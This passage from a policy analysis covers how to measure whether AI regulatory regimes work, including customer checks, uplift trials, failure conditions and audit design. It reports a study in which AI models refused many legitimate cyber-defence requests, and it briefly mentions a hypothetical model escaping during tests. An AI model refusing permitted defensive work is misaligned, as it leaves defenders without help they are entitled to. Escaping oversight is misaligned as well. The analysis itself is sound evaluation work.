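For a threshold design, an assessor would compare models just above and just below the EU's line of 10²⁵ training operations, but there are few such models, and developers can choose to stay below the line. Thresholds inside a customer check are more promising because many customers may be near them. If a developer demands identity documents from accounts that spend over $1,000 a month, the assessor can compare abuse on accounts just above and just below that amount. The comparison stops working once abusers learn the limit, because they can stay under it.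 American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and the Cato Institute points out that people who want to avoid a report split their deposits into smaller sums. A cluster of accounts spending just under $1,000 would be a sign that customers are avoiding the identity check in a similar way.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban and the Fable 5 suspension

Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI cut off users there while people in neighbouring countries kept access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public GitHub activity of over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two business days, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. The effect then disappeared. Meanwhile,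 Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

The 50% estimate is less certain than it sounds. It is a drop of 1.2 percentage points from an average daily chance of 2.4%. It was also the only statistically significant result among eight, because the researchers tested four measures of output separately for programmers with and without a listed organisation. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one significant result. The finding is somewhat more credible because it concerns releases, which were the researchers' preferred measure.

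Two later studies of the ban raise other problems. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with France and Portugal, and warns that the mix of users may differ between countries. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Italians could still use Claude, Bard and GitHub Copilot, so the ban shows the effect of losing one product rather than all AI. An assessor of customer checks needs a similar estimate, but for harm instead of programmers' output, because a customer refused by one developer can also turn to other suppliers.

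The 18 days without Fable 5 are a much weaker case. Anthropic cut off all users, which left no comparison group. The model had been on sale for only three days, so there is almost no "before" period, and it returned with a new classifier, so the "after" period covers a different product. Other companies' models don't provide a clean comparison either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

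An assessor could prepare for the next suspension by asking developers to restore access in random order over a week or two. The assessor should also name in advance the outcome they will measure. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* covers 324 papers that rely on 13 natural experiments. If AI researchers study a few suspensions that often, some of their findings will be flukes.

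### Why state laws make poor comparisons

Economists often compare states that adopted a law at different times. This works if the law affects only the states that adopted it. But a developer that serves one model with the same safeguards nationwide will protect Texans as much as Californians when it complies with California's law.

Suppose a California law leads developers to improve their safeguards everywhere, and AI-related incidents fall from 10 to 7 per million people in both California and Texas. A comparison of the two states would show no effect, although the law had prevented 30% of incidents in both. Sorting incidents by where the harm occurred doesn't solve the problem, because a criminal in Ohio can use a model run from Oregon to attack a hospital in California.

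Comparing places makes more sense when companies can change their practices in only one place, as OpenAI did in Italy and one employer did under New York City's hiring law. Before choosing a comparison, the assessor should ask each developer what it changed and for which users. If a developer made all its changes everywhere, the assessor has to compare developers covered by the regime with those that aren't.

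### A difference-in-differences calculation

Suppose that in the year a regime begins, incidents per million sessions fall from 8 to 5 on covered models and rise from 6 to 7 on uncovered ones. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second change from the first:

**effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)**

In this example, the estimated effect is (5 − 8) − (7 − 6) = −4. The assessor assumes that the figure for covered models would also have risen by 1 without the regime, from 8 to 9. Since it fell to 5, the assessor attributes a reduction of 4 to the regime.

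This relies on parallel trends, which means that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the regime. Nobody can observe that, but an assessor can check whether the groups moved together before the regime began. *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (2026) makes this check for the EU's rules on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency. It compares exchanges that serve regulated markets with global exchanges over 30 days, and finds that they moved together until the first group dropped certain coins. If incidents had already been falling by one a year for covered AI models while staying level for uncovered ones, that earlier trend would account for one of the four points.

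The assessor must also decide in advance whether to compare absolute or percentage changes. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage without the regime, covered models would have reached 9.3 instead of 9, and the estimated reduction would be 4.3 instead of 4. Chance creates more uncertainty than this choice does. With 10 million sessions in each group in each year, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 0.8 to 7.2.

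Displacement causes the largest error. If incidents on uncovered models rose because attackers moved there from covered ones, the regime caused the rise, so the rise should count against the regime instead of for it. The next table shows the net number of incidents prevented, assuming 10 million sessions a year on covered models.

| Share of the rise caused by displacement | Fall on covered models, per million sessions | Net incidents prevented, with 10 million uncovered sessions | Net incidents prevented, with 30 million uncovered sessions |
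|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Half | 3.5 | 30 | 20 |
| All | 3 | 20 | 0 |

In the bottom row, covered models would have stayed at 8 without the regime, so they had 30 fewer incidents with it. With 10 million uncovered sessions, 10 of those 30 incidents occurred on uncovered models instead. With 30 million, all 30 did, so the regime prevented none. The standard method would give an estimate of 40 prevented incidents in every case.

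Economists studying patents and policing have faced the same problem. *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) re-examines the American government's decision to license enemy-owned patents after the First World War. The licences affected 336 of 7,248 chemical categories, and the original study used all the others as its comparison. But 1,594 of these were closely related to a licensed category, so the licences may have affected them too. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) re-examines a study of car theft in Buenos Aires, where police began guarding certain buildings after a terrorist attack. Thieves could have moved to the next street, so the paper treats areas more than two blocks away as the group most plausibly unaffected.

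For AI models, the equivalent of distance is how easily an attacker could switch. Suppose a third of uncovered sessions are on models good enough to replace the covered ones, and incidents there rose from 6 to 9 per million, while the weaker models stayed at 6. The average for uncovered models rises from 6 to 7, but the fact that only the better models got worse suggests displacement. With only the weaker models as the comparison, the estimated fall on covered models is 3 per million instead of 4. The better models may also have become more dangerous that year for other reasons, so this isn't proof of displacement. Records of banned customers who reappear with another supplier would help show whether attackers switched.

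### Trials with people

An experiment on a whole regime would be difficult, but researchers can run one on a single step toward harm. Several have measured how much a model adds to a person's chance of success. Researchers call this "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI.

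Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what they describe as the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience access to the best models of mid-2025 as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

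| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task, pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row gives the preregistered result, which shows no significant difference. Its interval includes both a large reduction and more than a doubling, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers devised the analysis behind the pooled estimate after seeing how few people finished.

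The result also applies to models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. A newer trial might therefore find a larger effect, though better advice may not help people whose problem is unsteady hands or contaminated cells.

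Results vary with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices attempted biology problems on a computer. Those with AI did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts, despite the models' safeguards. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, and the researchers confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. The researchers tested people who used the model from the start separately from people who used it to improve an existing plan. An assessor of customer checks should do the same, since an attacker may draft a plan with an open-weight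 model and apply to a restricted tier only for help with the difficult parts.

These results should not be averaged. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that estimates from written tests and laboratory work should not be compared directly, and that how much an attacker gains from a model depends on who the attacker is. Lone novices get information but may lack the skill to use it, while organised groups can combine the model's help with their own equipment and staff. METR stresses that the trial by Hong and colleagues covers only one kind of threat, a novice doing laboratory work.

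The more important limit for judging a regime is that no published trial appears to have compared people using the same model with safeguards on and off. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers off, so their result helps to estimate what happens if safeguards fail. They blocked all AI for the other group, whereas a real customer whom a developer turns away could use an open-weight model. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) does compare safeguards, but on a benchmark, and it says that claims about human capability need other evidence. It also records where each block happens between the user and the model, because an assessor could otherwise credit a new filter with refusals that the model's provider was already making.

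A trial that served an assessor better would have four groups. The success rates here are invented.

| What participants can use | Share who finish the task |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 6% |
| Internet and a covered model with safeguards | 8% |
| Internet and the best open-weight model | 13% |
| Internet and the covered model without safeguards | 16% |

The safeguards seem to remove 8 of the 10 percentage points the model adds. But people the safeguards stop can switch to the open-weight model and succeed 13% of the time, so the real reduction may be only 3 points. Researchers would need about 255 people in each group to reliably distinguish 8% from 16%, but over 2,100 in each to distinguish 13% from 16%.

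METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million and says that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. It recommends a trial about every six months, because a developer can tighten the safeguards on a released model after a bad result. Developers can't do this with an open-weight model, so it has to be tested before release. Even a large trial would measure only how much the model raises the chance of success, not the other three factors in the chain from attempts to losses.

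### Harms that have never happened

No trial or count can measure the effect on a catastrophe that has never occurred, so an assessor has to rely on expert judgement. Asking a panel for one number invites guesswork. A structured estimate has five steps:

1. Define the event and the period, such as an AI-assisted epidemic with 100,000 deaths by 2030.
2. Break it into the steps an attacker must complete.
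3. Have each expert privately give a low, middle and high estimate for each step, with and without the regime.
4. Test the experts on related questions with known answers, and give more weight to those who do well.
5. Let them read one another's reasons and revise, then publish both rounds and the full spread.

The fourth step matters because experts can be badly wrong. In a survey that accompanied the trial by Hong and colleagues, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed respondents the trial's result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk became much closer. That is encouraging if they were responding to the evidence, but people also shift towards each other's estimates because they dislike standing out.

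An assessor can decide how far new evidence should move an estimate by using Bayesian updating, the same multiplication of odds that Kaur applies to clean test results. Someone might have thought, before the trial, that AI was equally likely to double a novice's chance of finishing or to make no difference. Judging from the published interval, the main result is about three times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the chance, so their confidence in a doubling should fall from 50% to about 25%. The pooled estimate of 1.42 hardly favours either view, because it is almost exactly halfway between no effect and a doubling in ratio terms.

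The same calculation shows that a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the regime works. Suppose the annual risk is 1% if the regime has no effect and 0.5% if it works, and the assessor initially considers the two equally likely. A year without a catastrophe would raise the probability that the regime works from 50% to about 50.1%.

| Years without a catastrophe | Probability if the regime is idle | Probability if it works | Resulting confidence that it works |
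|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 62% |

Reaching 95% confidence this way would take nearly 600 years. A single catastrophe would only reduce confidence that the regime works from 50% to 33%, because a catastrophe is twice as likely under the idle regime. Investigating how it happened would be far more informative, because it could show whether the attacker passed a customer check or never needed to.

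Tests of the earlier steps can change an estimate much faster. Suppose a working check lets in 10% of testers with false identities and an ineffective one lets in 60%. If 3 of 20 testers get in, that result is about 4,500 times as probable with a working check as with an ineffective one. The assessor can then use the result in the experts' chain. If the experts believe a model adds 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk of a catastrophe, and the check stops three-quarters of the people who would misuse the model, the check removes at most 0.3 points. If half of the people it stops switch to a model that gives 70% as much help, it removes about 0.2. The test results are solid, but the 0.4 is still a judgement, and any error in it affects the final estimate.

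### The view that the effect cannot be known

Sceptics can raise a serious objection to attempts to isolate the regime's effect. There are too few developers for an experiment, developers change everything at once, attackers move between models, and there is no record of the worst harms. Evaluators then have to rely on expert estimates that nobody can check. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug regulators have an easier task because they usually know which injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and run trials large enough for many of those injuries to appear. With AI, they write, people may not know what could go wrong, let alone how likely it is.

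For catastrophes, the sceptics are largely right. An assessor can estimate a range for the regime's effect and explain what the estimate is based on, but will probably never be able to confirm it. The same uncertainty applies to the claim that the regime achieves nothing.

The objection is much weaker for harms that happen often. Ransomware attacks, abusive accounts and unsafe actions by agents are common enough to compare between groups, if someone records them. It is also easier to show that part of a regime has failed than that the whole regime works. If testers with false identities gain access as often after a new check as before, the check is not keeping out people like them, even if little harm occurred that year.

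Some of the ignorance is also avoidable. When a developer introduces a check for every customer on the same day, an assessor has no comparison group. Carpenter and Ezell argue that policy experiments and better tests could overcome some of the problems they identify. A developer could introduce its next identity check for a new random tenth of its customers each week, which would delay full coverage by nine weeks and leave a comparison group until the final week.

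## How to set failure conditions and weigh the costs

A failure condition is an agreement, made in advance, that a particular result will oblige those responsible to conclude that part of the regime is not working. Without one, suppose a second team re-tests the models an evaluator passed and finds that a fifth of the passes were wrong. The regulator could dismiss the errors as early problems while a critic treats them as a sign that the regime has failed, and neither would have to concede.

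### What a usable condition contains

A usable failure condition has a measure, a threshold, a data source that the regulated company doesn't control, an owner, a date and a required response. In the invented hospital regime, for example, the regulator's testers could submit 100 applications to Model C's restricted tier under false identities during 2028. If 35 or more were admitted, the regulator's head of enforcement would have to halt new admissions within 14 days.

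If a failure condition leaves out any part, somebody can avoid the conclusion. A developer that supplied the testers could pick unskilled ones. If the condition didn't name who was responsible, every official could wait for another to act.

American bank reporting has had a numerical target and several reviews, but apparently no automatic consequence for missing the target. The Cato Institute recounts that Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to cut reports of large cash transactions by at least 30%. In 2001 Congress found that the volume of reports was again interfering with law enforcement, and in 2020 it ordered the Treasury to reconsider the $10,000 reporting threshold. Cato judges that these efforts failed. Congress could instead have made the threshold rise automatically if the number of reports didn't fall.

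The figure of 35 testers allows for chance. In the hospital example, the check prevents exactly the minimum of 30 attacks a year if attackers get the tier in 25% of attempts. With 100 test applications, the assessor can sort the results into three ranges:

- **16 or fewer get in.** The check passes, because the 95% range for its true rate lies entirely below 25%.
- **17 to 34 get in.** The result is unclear, and the testers must send more applications by a set date.
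- **35 or more get in.** The check fails, because the range lies entirely above 25%.

A check that really admits 10% of impostors would pass about 98% of the time, and one that admits 40% would fail about 87% of the time. With 400 applications, the unclear range would shrink to roughly 21–29%.

### Ten conditions

The thresholds in this table are illustrations. An assessor would calculate new ones for a real regime and allow for chance in each.

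| Area | The regime fails if | Reason for the threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | More than 10% of covered releases have no model report after 30 days | Too many customers would be choosing models without seeing the test results | Repair |
| Disclosure | Readers of the confidential report estimate at least three times the risk that readers of the public one do | A gap that large could change a decision to buy or restrict a model | Repair |
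| Evaluation | Evaluators catch fewer than 60% of models with planted flaws | Below roughly this level, a pass no longer halves the danger in the earlier invented case | Purpose |
| Evaluation | A developer releases even one model with a serious finding unresolved | A test that nobody acts on prevents nothing | Purpose |
| Auditing | More than 10% of re-tested passes were wrong | Gujarat's reforms cut false passes to about 5% of readings, and AI is harder to test | Repair |
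| Customer checks | More than 25% of testers with false identities get in | The hospital check would cost more than it saves | Purpose |
| Customer checks | The developer refuses more than 5% of qualified, honest testers | Defenders would lose tools that attackers may find elsewhere | Repair |
| Displacement | More than 70% of blocked attackers switch to a model that gives 70% as much help | The hospital check would prevent fewer than 30 attacks a year | Purpose |
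| Harm | The whole plausible range for attacks prevented is below the minimum | The data would rule out a worthwhile effect | Purpose |
| Any | The owner cannot report the measure by its deadline | Otherwise a regime could avoid failing by collecting no data | Depends on the cause |

The last column separates faults that officials or developers can repair from results that defeat the regime's purpose. To classify a result, an assessor can substitute it into the chain from attempts to losses and keep everything else as planned. Late model reports barely change the number of attacks on hospitals, so a fine is proportionate. But if nine in ten blocked attackers switch to the open-weight model, even a hospital check that stops every impostor would prevent slightly fewer than 30 attacks.

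A fault that officials call repairable also needs a deadline for the repair. If back-checks still find too many wrong passes a year later, the assessor should treat the certificates as worthless until someone shows otherwise.

### When nobody can measure the result

Officials will probably encounter the last condition in the table before most of the others. Khan points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and expects the methods and institutions that OpenAI's plan relies on to take years to build. Because that plan doesn't make developers wait for a late evaluation, they benefit when a measurement is missing.

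The right response depends on why the measurement is missing:

- If the developer withheld data, it should pay a penalty and lose the benefit of any certificate that depended on the data.
- If the agency lacked staff, the legislature should pay for them or drop the duty.
- If no method exists, officials should stop claiming that the regime reduces that risk, and fund work on a method.

Repealing the duty automatically would be a mistake, because not knowing whether a safeguard works is not evidence that it doesn't. Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether a safeguard works, so the failure conditions for them should apply to steps that assessors can test, for example by measuring how many impostors pass the customer checks.

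### Delays, refusals, leaks and entry costs

A regime can reduce attacks and still do more harm than good. The assessor should therefore list the costs, like the harms, before any results arrive. Four costs matter most, and researchers have measured some of them much more thoroughly than others.

**Delayed releases.** Nobody appears to have measured how many days certification adds to a release. The nearest figures are the executive order's limit of 30 days and the 18-day suspension of Fable 5. An assessor can measure the delay by recording when a developer finished its own tests, when the outside review ended and when the model went on sale. Waiting can also leave systems exposed for longer. If defenders with a new model would fix half of their remaining exposed systems every two months, a 30-day delay means that 29% of the exposed systems are still open on day 30 when they could have been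 fixed.

**Models sometimes refuse legitimate defenders.** *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures. It examined 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models during a national cyber-defence competition. The students were protecting live systems from professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The overall refusal rate was 43.8% for requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% for requests to analyse malicious software.

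The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to leave out the claim of permission, the 21.8% fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be luck, because a refused request sometimes works on a second attempt even without rewording. All three models date from 2024, and the study counted vague answers as refusals. It also measured how models respond, not how staff decide on applications, so only honest test applicants can show how many researchers a restricted tier turns away.

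**Exposed identity data.** In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said a breach at a contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The size of such a leak depends heavily on how long a company keeps its records. Suppose 200,000 people a year send a developer their ID, and there is a 2% chance each year that a thief copies every ID the developer has stored. If the developer keeps IDs for five years, it holds a million of them, and the expected exposure is 20,000 people a year. If it deletes them after 30 days, the expected exposure is about 330. The Cato Institute notes that banks must keep certain records for five years and expects regulators to want a similar rule for AI logs.

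Audit costs can favour large firms. Khan describes audits and pre-release evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches as it tries to enter the frontier market, and notes that OpenAI's plan leaves open who pays. The FRONTIER Act would impose the audit later in a company's growth. In the text now before the U.S. House of Representatives, the yearly audit would apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. If audits cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 1.5% of yearly AI spending at a company that just meets the $1 billion threshold, and 0.15% at one that spends $10 billion over the same three years. The assessor should track this percentage by company size, along with the number of new developers entering the market.

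The largest figure for compliance costs comes from banking, where Cato puts them at $59 billion for a year in which banks filed 28 million reports, or about $2,100 per report. That money also paid for identity checks and record-keeping, so the average overstates the cost of one more report. An AI regime with a few hundred approved partners would cost far less, but a duty to monitor every customer who does cyber work might not.

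### Privacy and security

Civil libertarians object that these burdens fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example with 200,000 applicants, the check flagged 22 honest people for every malicious one. Cato adds that some people will move to foreign or open-weight tools that no American developer can monitor, because they fear the government may read their questions. The checks could therefore reduce security as well as privacy. Cato also warns that broad duties would turn AI developers into agents of the state, as the bank-reporting law lets the Treasury do with financial institutions.

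The security argument for a check starts from the size of the possible harm. In the earlier expert estimate, a check reduced annual catastrophic risk by about 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, the check prevents 200 expected deaths a year, which would justify a great deal of inconvenience. However, this result depends on the 0.2 figure, which is still a judgement.

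Supporters of checks can reasonably argue that checks also help defenders. A model can't verify a student's claim to have permission, and the claim may even make it more likely to refuse. But a developer that has verified a hospital's security team can give that team a version that refuses less. The check then gives honest users more access than a blanket refusal would, though not more than open sale would.

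The security and civil-liberties sides are mostly arguing about different checks. The security case is stronger for checks on the small group that wants the most dangerous capabilities, and even Cato accepts some of those, but the civil-liberties case is stronger for checks on millions of ordinary customers, because very few of them are misusers and the database would be huge. An assessor can set a separate failure condition for privacy, such as any use of customer logs for anything other than investigating misuse, or a survey in which more than 10% of security researchers say they have stopped asking legitimate questions.

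### A scorecard for the invented cyber model

It is June 2029, and the assessor has the results for Model C. All the numbers are invented. The last column converts each result into a mark out of 100, as a ministry or company might do for a summary. The mark is the percentage of files, passes or applicants that were satisfactory, or the percentage of attackers who didn't switch. An unclear result gets 50.

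| Part | Result for 2028 (95% range) | Threshold | Verdict | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 99% of required documents were on time | At least 90% | Pass | 99 |
| Auditing | 24 of 120 re-tested passes were wrong (13% to 28%) | At most 10% | Fail, repairable | 80 |
| Identity checks | 10 of 100 false applicants got in (5% to 18%) | At most 25% | Pass | 90 |
| Displacement | 170 of 200 blocked attackers switched to an open-weight model (79% to 90%) | At most 70% | Fail, defeats the purpose | 15 |
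| Harm | Hospitals reported 158 successful attacks (134 to 185) | At least 30 fewer than the 180 expected without the check | Unclear | 50 |

The average mark of 67 is misleading because averaging lets a high mark in one part make up for a low mark in another. In the chain from attempts to losses, failure at one step can cancel the benefit of all the others. If every blocked attacker had switched to an equally good model, the check would have prevented no attacks, but the average would still have been 64. Adding easy measures also raises the average. Two more compliance measures at 99 would lift it from 67 to 76 without protecting any more hospitals.

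Putting the results into the chain gives a more useful answer. Before displacement, an identity check this good prevents 60 attacks a year. If 85% of the blocked attackers switch and keep 70% of the help, the number falls to about 24:

**60 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.7) ≈ 24**

At $2 million each, those 24 attacks would have cost $49 million, which is less than the $60 million spent on the checks. Suppose the assessor, using a costing rule fixed in advance, also measured $12 million in losses from wrongful refusals and delays. The checks would then have to prevent 36 attacks to break even. Even perfect identity checks would prevent only 32 at this level of displacement, so there is little point in spending more on document verification.

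The harm count is inconclusive because a result of 158 attacks is compatible with both 180, which would mean no effect, and 150, which would be the smallest worthwhile reduction. It is evidence against the original forecast of 120, though weaker evidence if one gang hit many hospitals at once.

The regulator should therefore make a separate decision about each part:

1. **End the broad customer check on Model C**, unless the companies that host the open-weight model agree to check customers too. The developer can keep a check on any capability that the open-weight model lacks.
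2. **Stop relying on the evaluators' certificates.** A second team re-tests the remaining passes, the regulator changes how it assigns and pays evaluators, and a new back-check follows within six months.
3. **Keep the disclosure duties**, which cost little and gave the assessor some of the evidence.
4. **Start again with the next model.** If Model D is well ahead of every open-weight rival, a customer check may be worth its cost for several months.

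The developer may object that the check gave hospitals time to repair their systems before the open-weight model appeared. That could be a large benefit, and an assessor who planned for it would have data on how many systems hospitals repaired. If the original claim didn't include this benefit, the objection is a reason to design the next test better, but not to change this verdict. The regime's other claim, about Model C escaping during tests, needs a separate verdict because customer checks don't affect whether it escapes.

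### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the June discussion draft, would end its disclosure duties three years after enactment. According to DLA Piper, the duty to hire licensed verifiers would also last three years.

If Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, large developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish their safety frameworks. CAISI's director would have to send Congress a first report the same day, before the frameworks had produced any results. The duties would lapse on 1 January 2030, so Congress would have to decide during 2029 whether to renew them, with one full year of evidence. A year is long enough for hundreds of test applications and a thorough back-check, but detecting a fall from 100 severe incidents a year to 70 takes about 18 months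 of data both before and after the change.

The draft's sunset has a date and a response but no measure or threshold. If Congress were deadlocked in 2029, the regime would lapse whether or not it worked. The draft also gives the director a conflict of interest, because the director would both license the verifiers and report to Congress on their audits. The report would have to cover incidents, gaps in the director's legal powers and possible changes to definitions, but it would not have to estimate the harm prevented.

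### Reviews in the FRONTIER Act

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill has no sunset clause and relies on reviews, which vary in quality.

Officials would have to review the rules for safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. But they could only raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computation, as the figures for Kimi K2.5 suggest they might, officials could not lower the computing threshold to cover those models, even if a review found the gap.

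The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many licensed verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the AI industry. Congress could make this report far more informative by requiring it to include the share of passes that turn out to be wrong. The bill already lets officials order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. These assessments would supply the data if a different verifier carried them out.

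The bill's rule on revoking licences is close to a real failure condition. Officials must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. A verifier keeps its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out, so it has good reason to report bad news. But the rule sets no numerical threshold or deadline, so officials could avoid revoking a licence by never formally finding that the models fell short.

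The emergency powers have the best design. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Commerce Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. To renew a final order, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time. Congress could apply the same principle to customer checks by making each one expire unless its owner shows that it still stops impostors and that most of those it stops don't go elsewhere.

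### Who should judge

No AI regime appears to have changed because its own scheduled review found it was failing. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, and New York narrowed its definition of a safety incident, but both made these changes before the duties took effect, so neither change could have been based on results. Virginia has ordered a study of whether licensed verifiers are feasible before creating any, according to DLA Piper.

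New York City's hiring law is the closest case, and its review came from an outside auditor, the State Comptroller. After the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, the city department that enforces the law promised written complaint procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of employers' hiring tools, DLA Piper reports. These promises change how officials plan to enforce the law, but nobody has yet shown that more employers comply.

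The Comptroller was independent enough to criticize agencies openly. The same office found in 2025 that New York State's own agencies lacked an effective framework for governing AI, according to City & State. But it could only make recommendations, and the department rejected the two most likely to reveal hidden violations.

An audit office is therefore a good choice to judge whether a regime has met a failure condition, but the legislature has to write the response into law. The regulator should collect the data and may comment on the verdict, but should not be able to change it. Thresholds will sometimes need revision as models improve. Khan argues that an agency revising binding rules should have to publish its reasons and invite comments, so that companies can plan and can't quietly shape the result. For failure conditions, the legislature should also require that a new threshold apply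 only to results nobody has seen yet.
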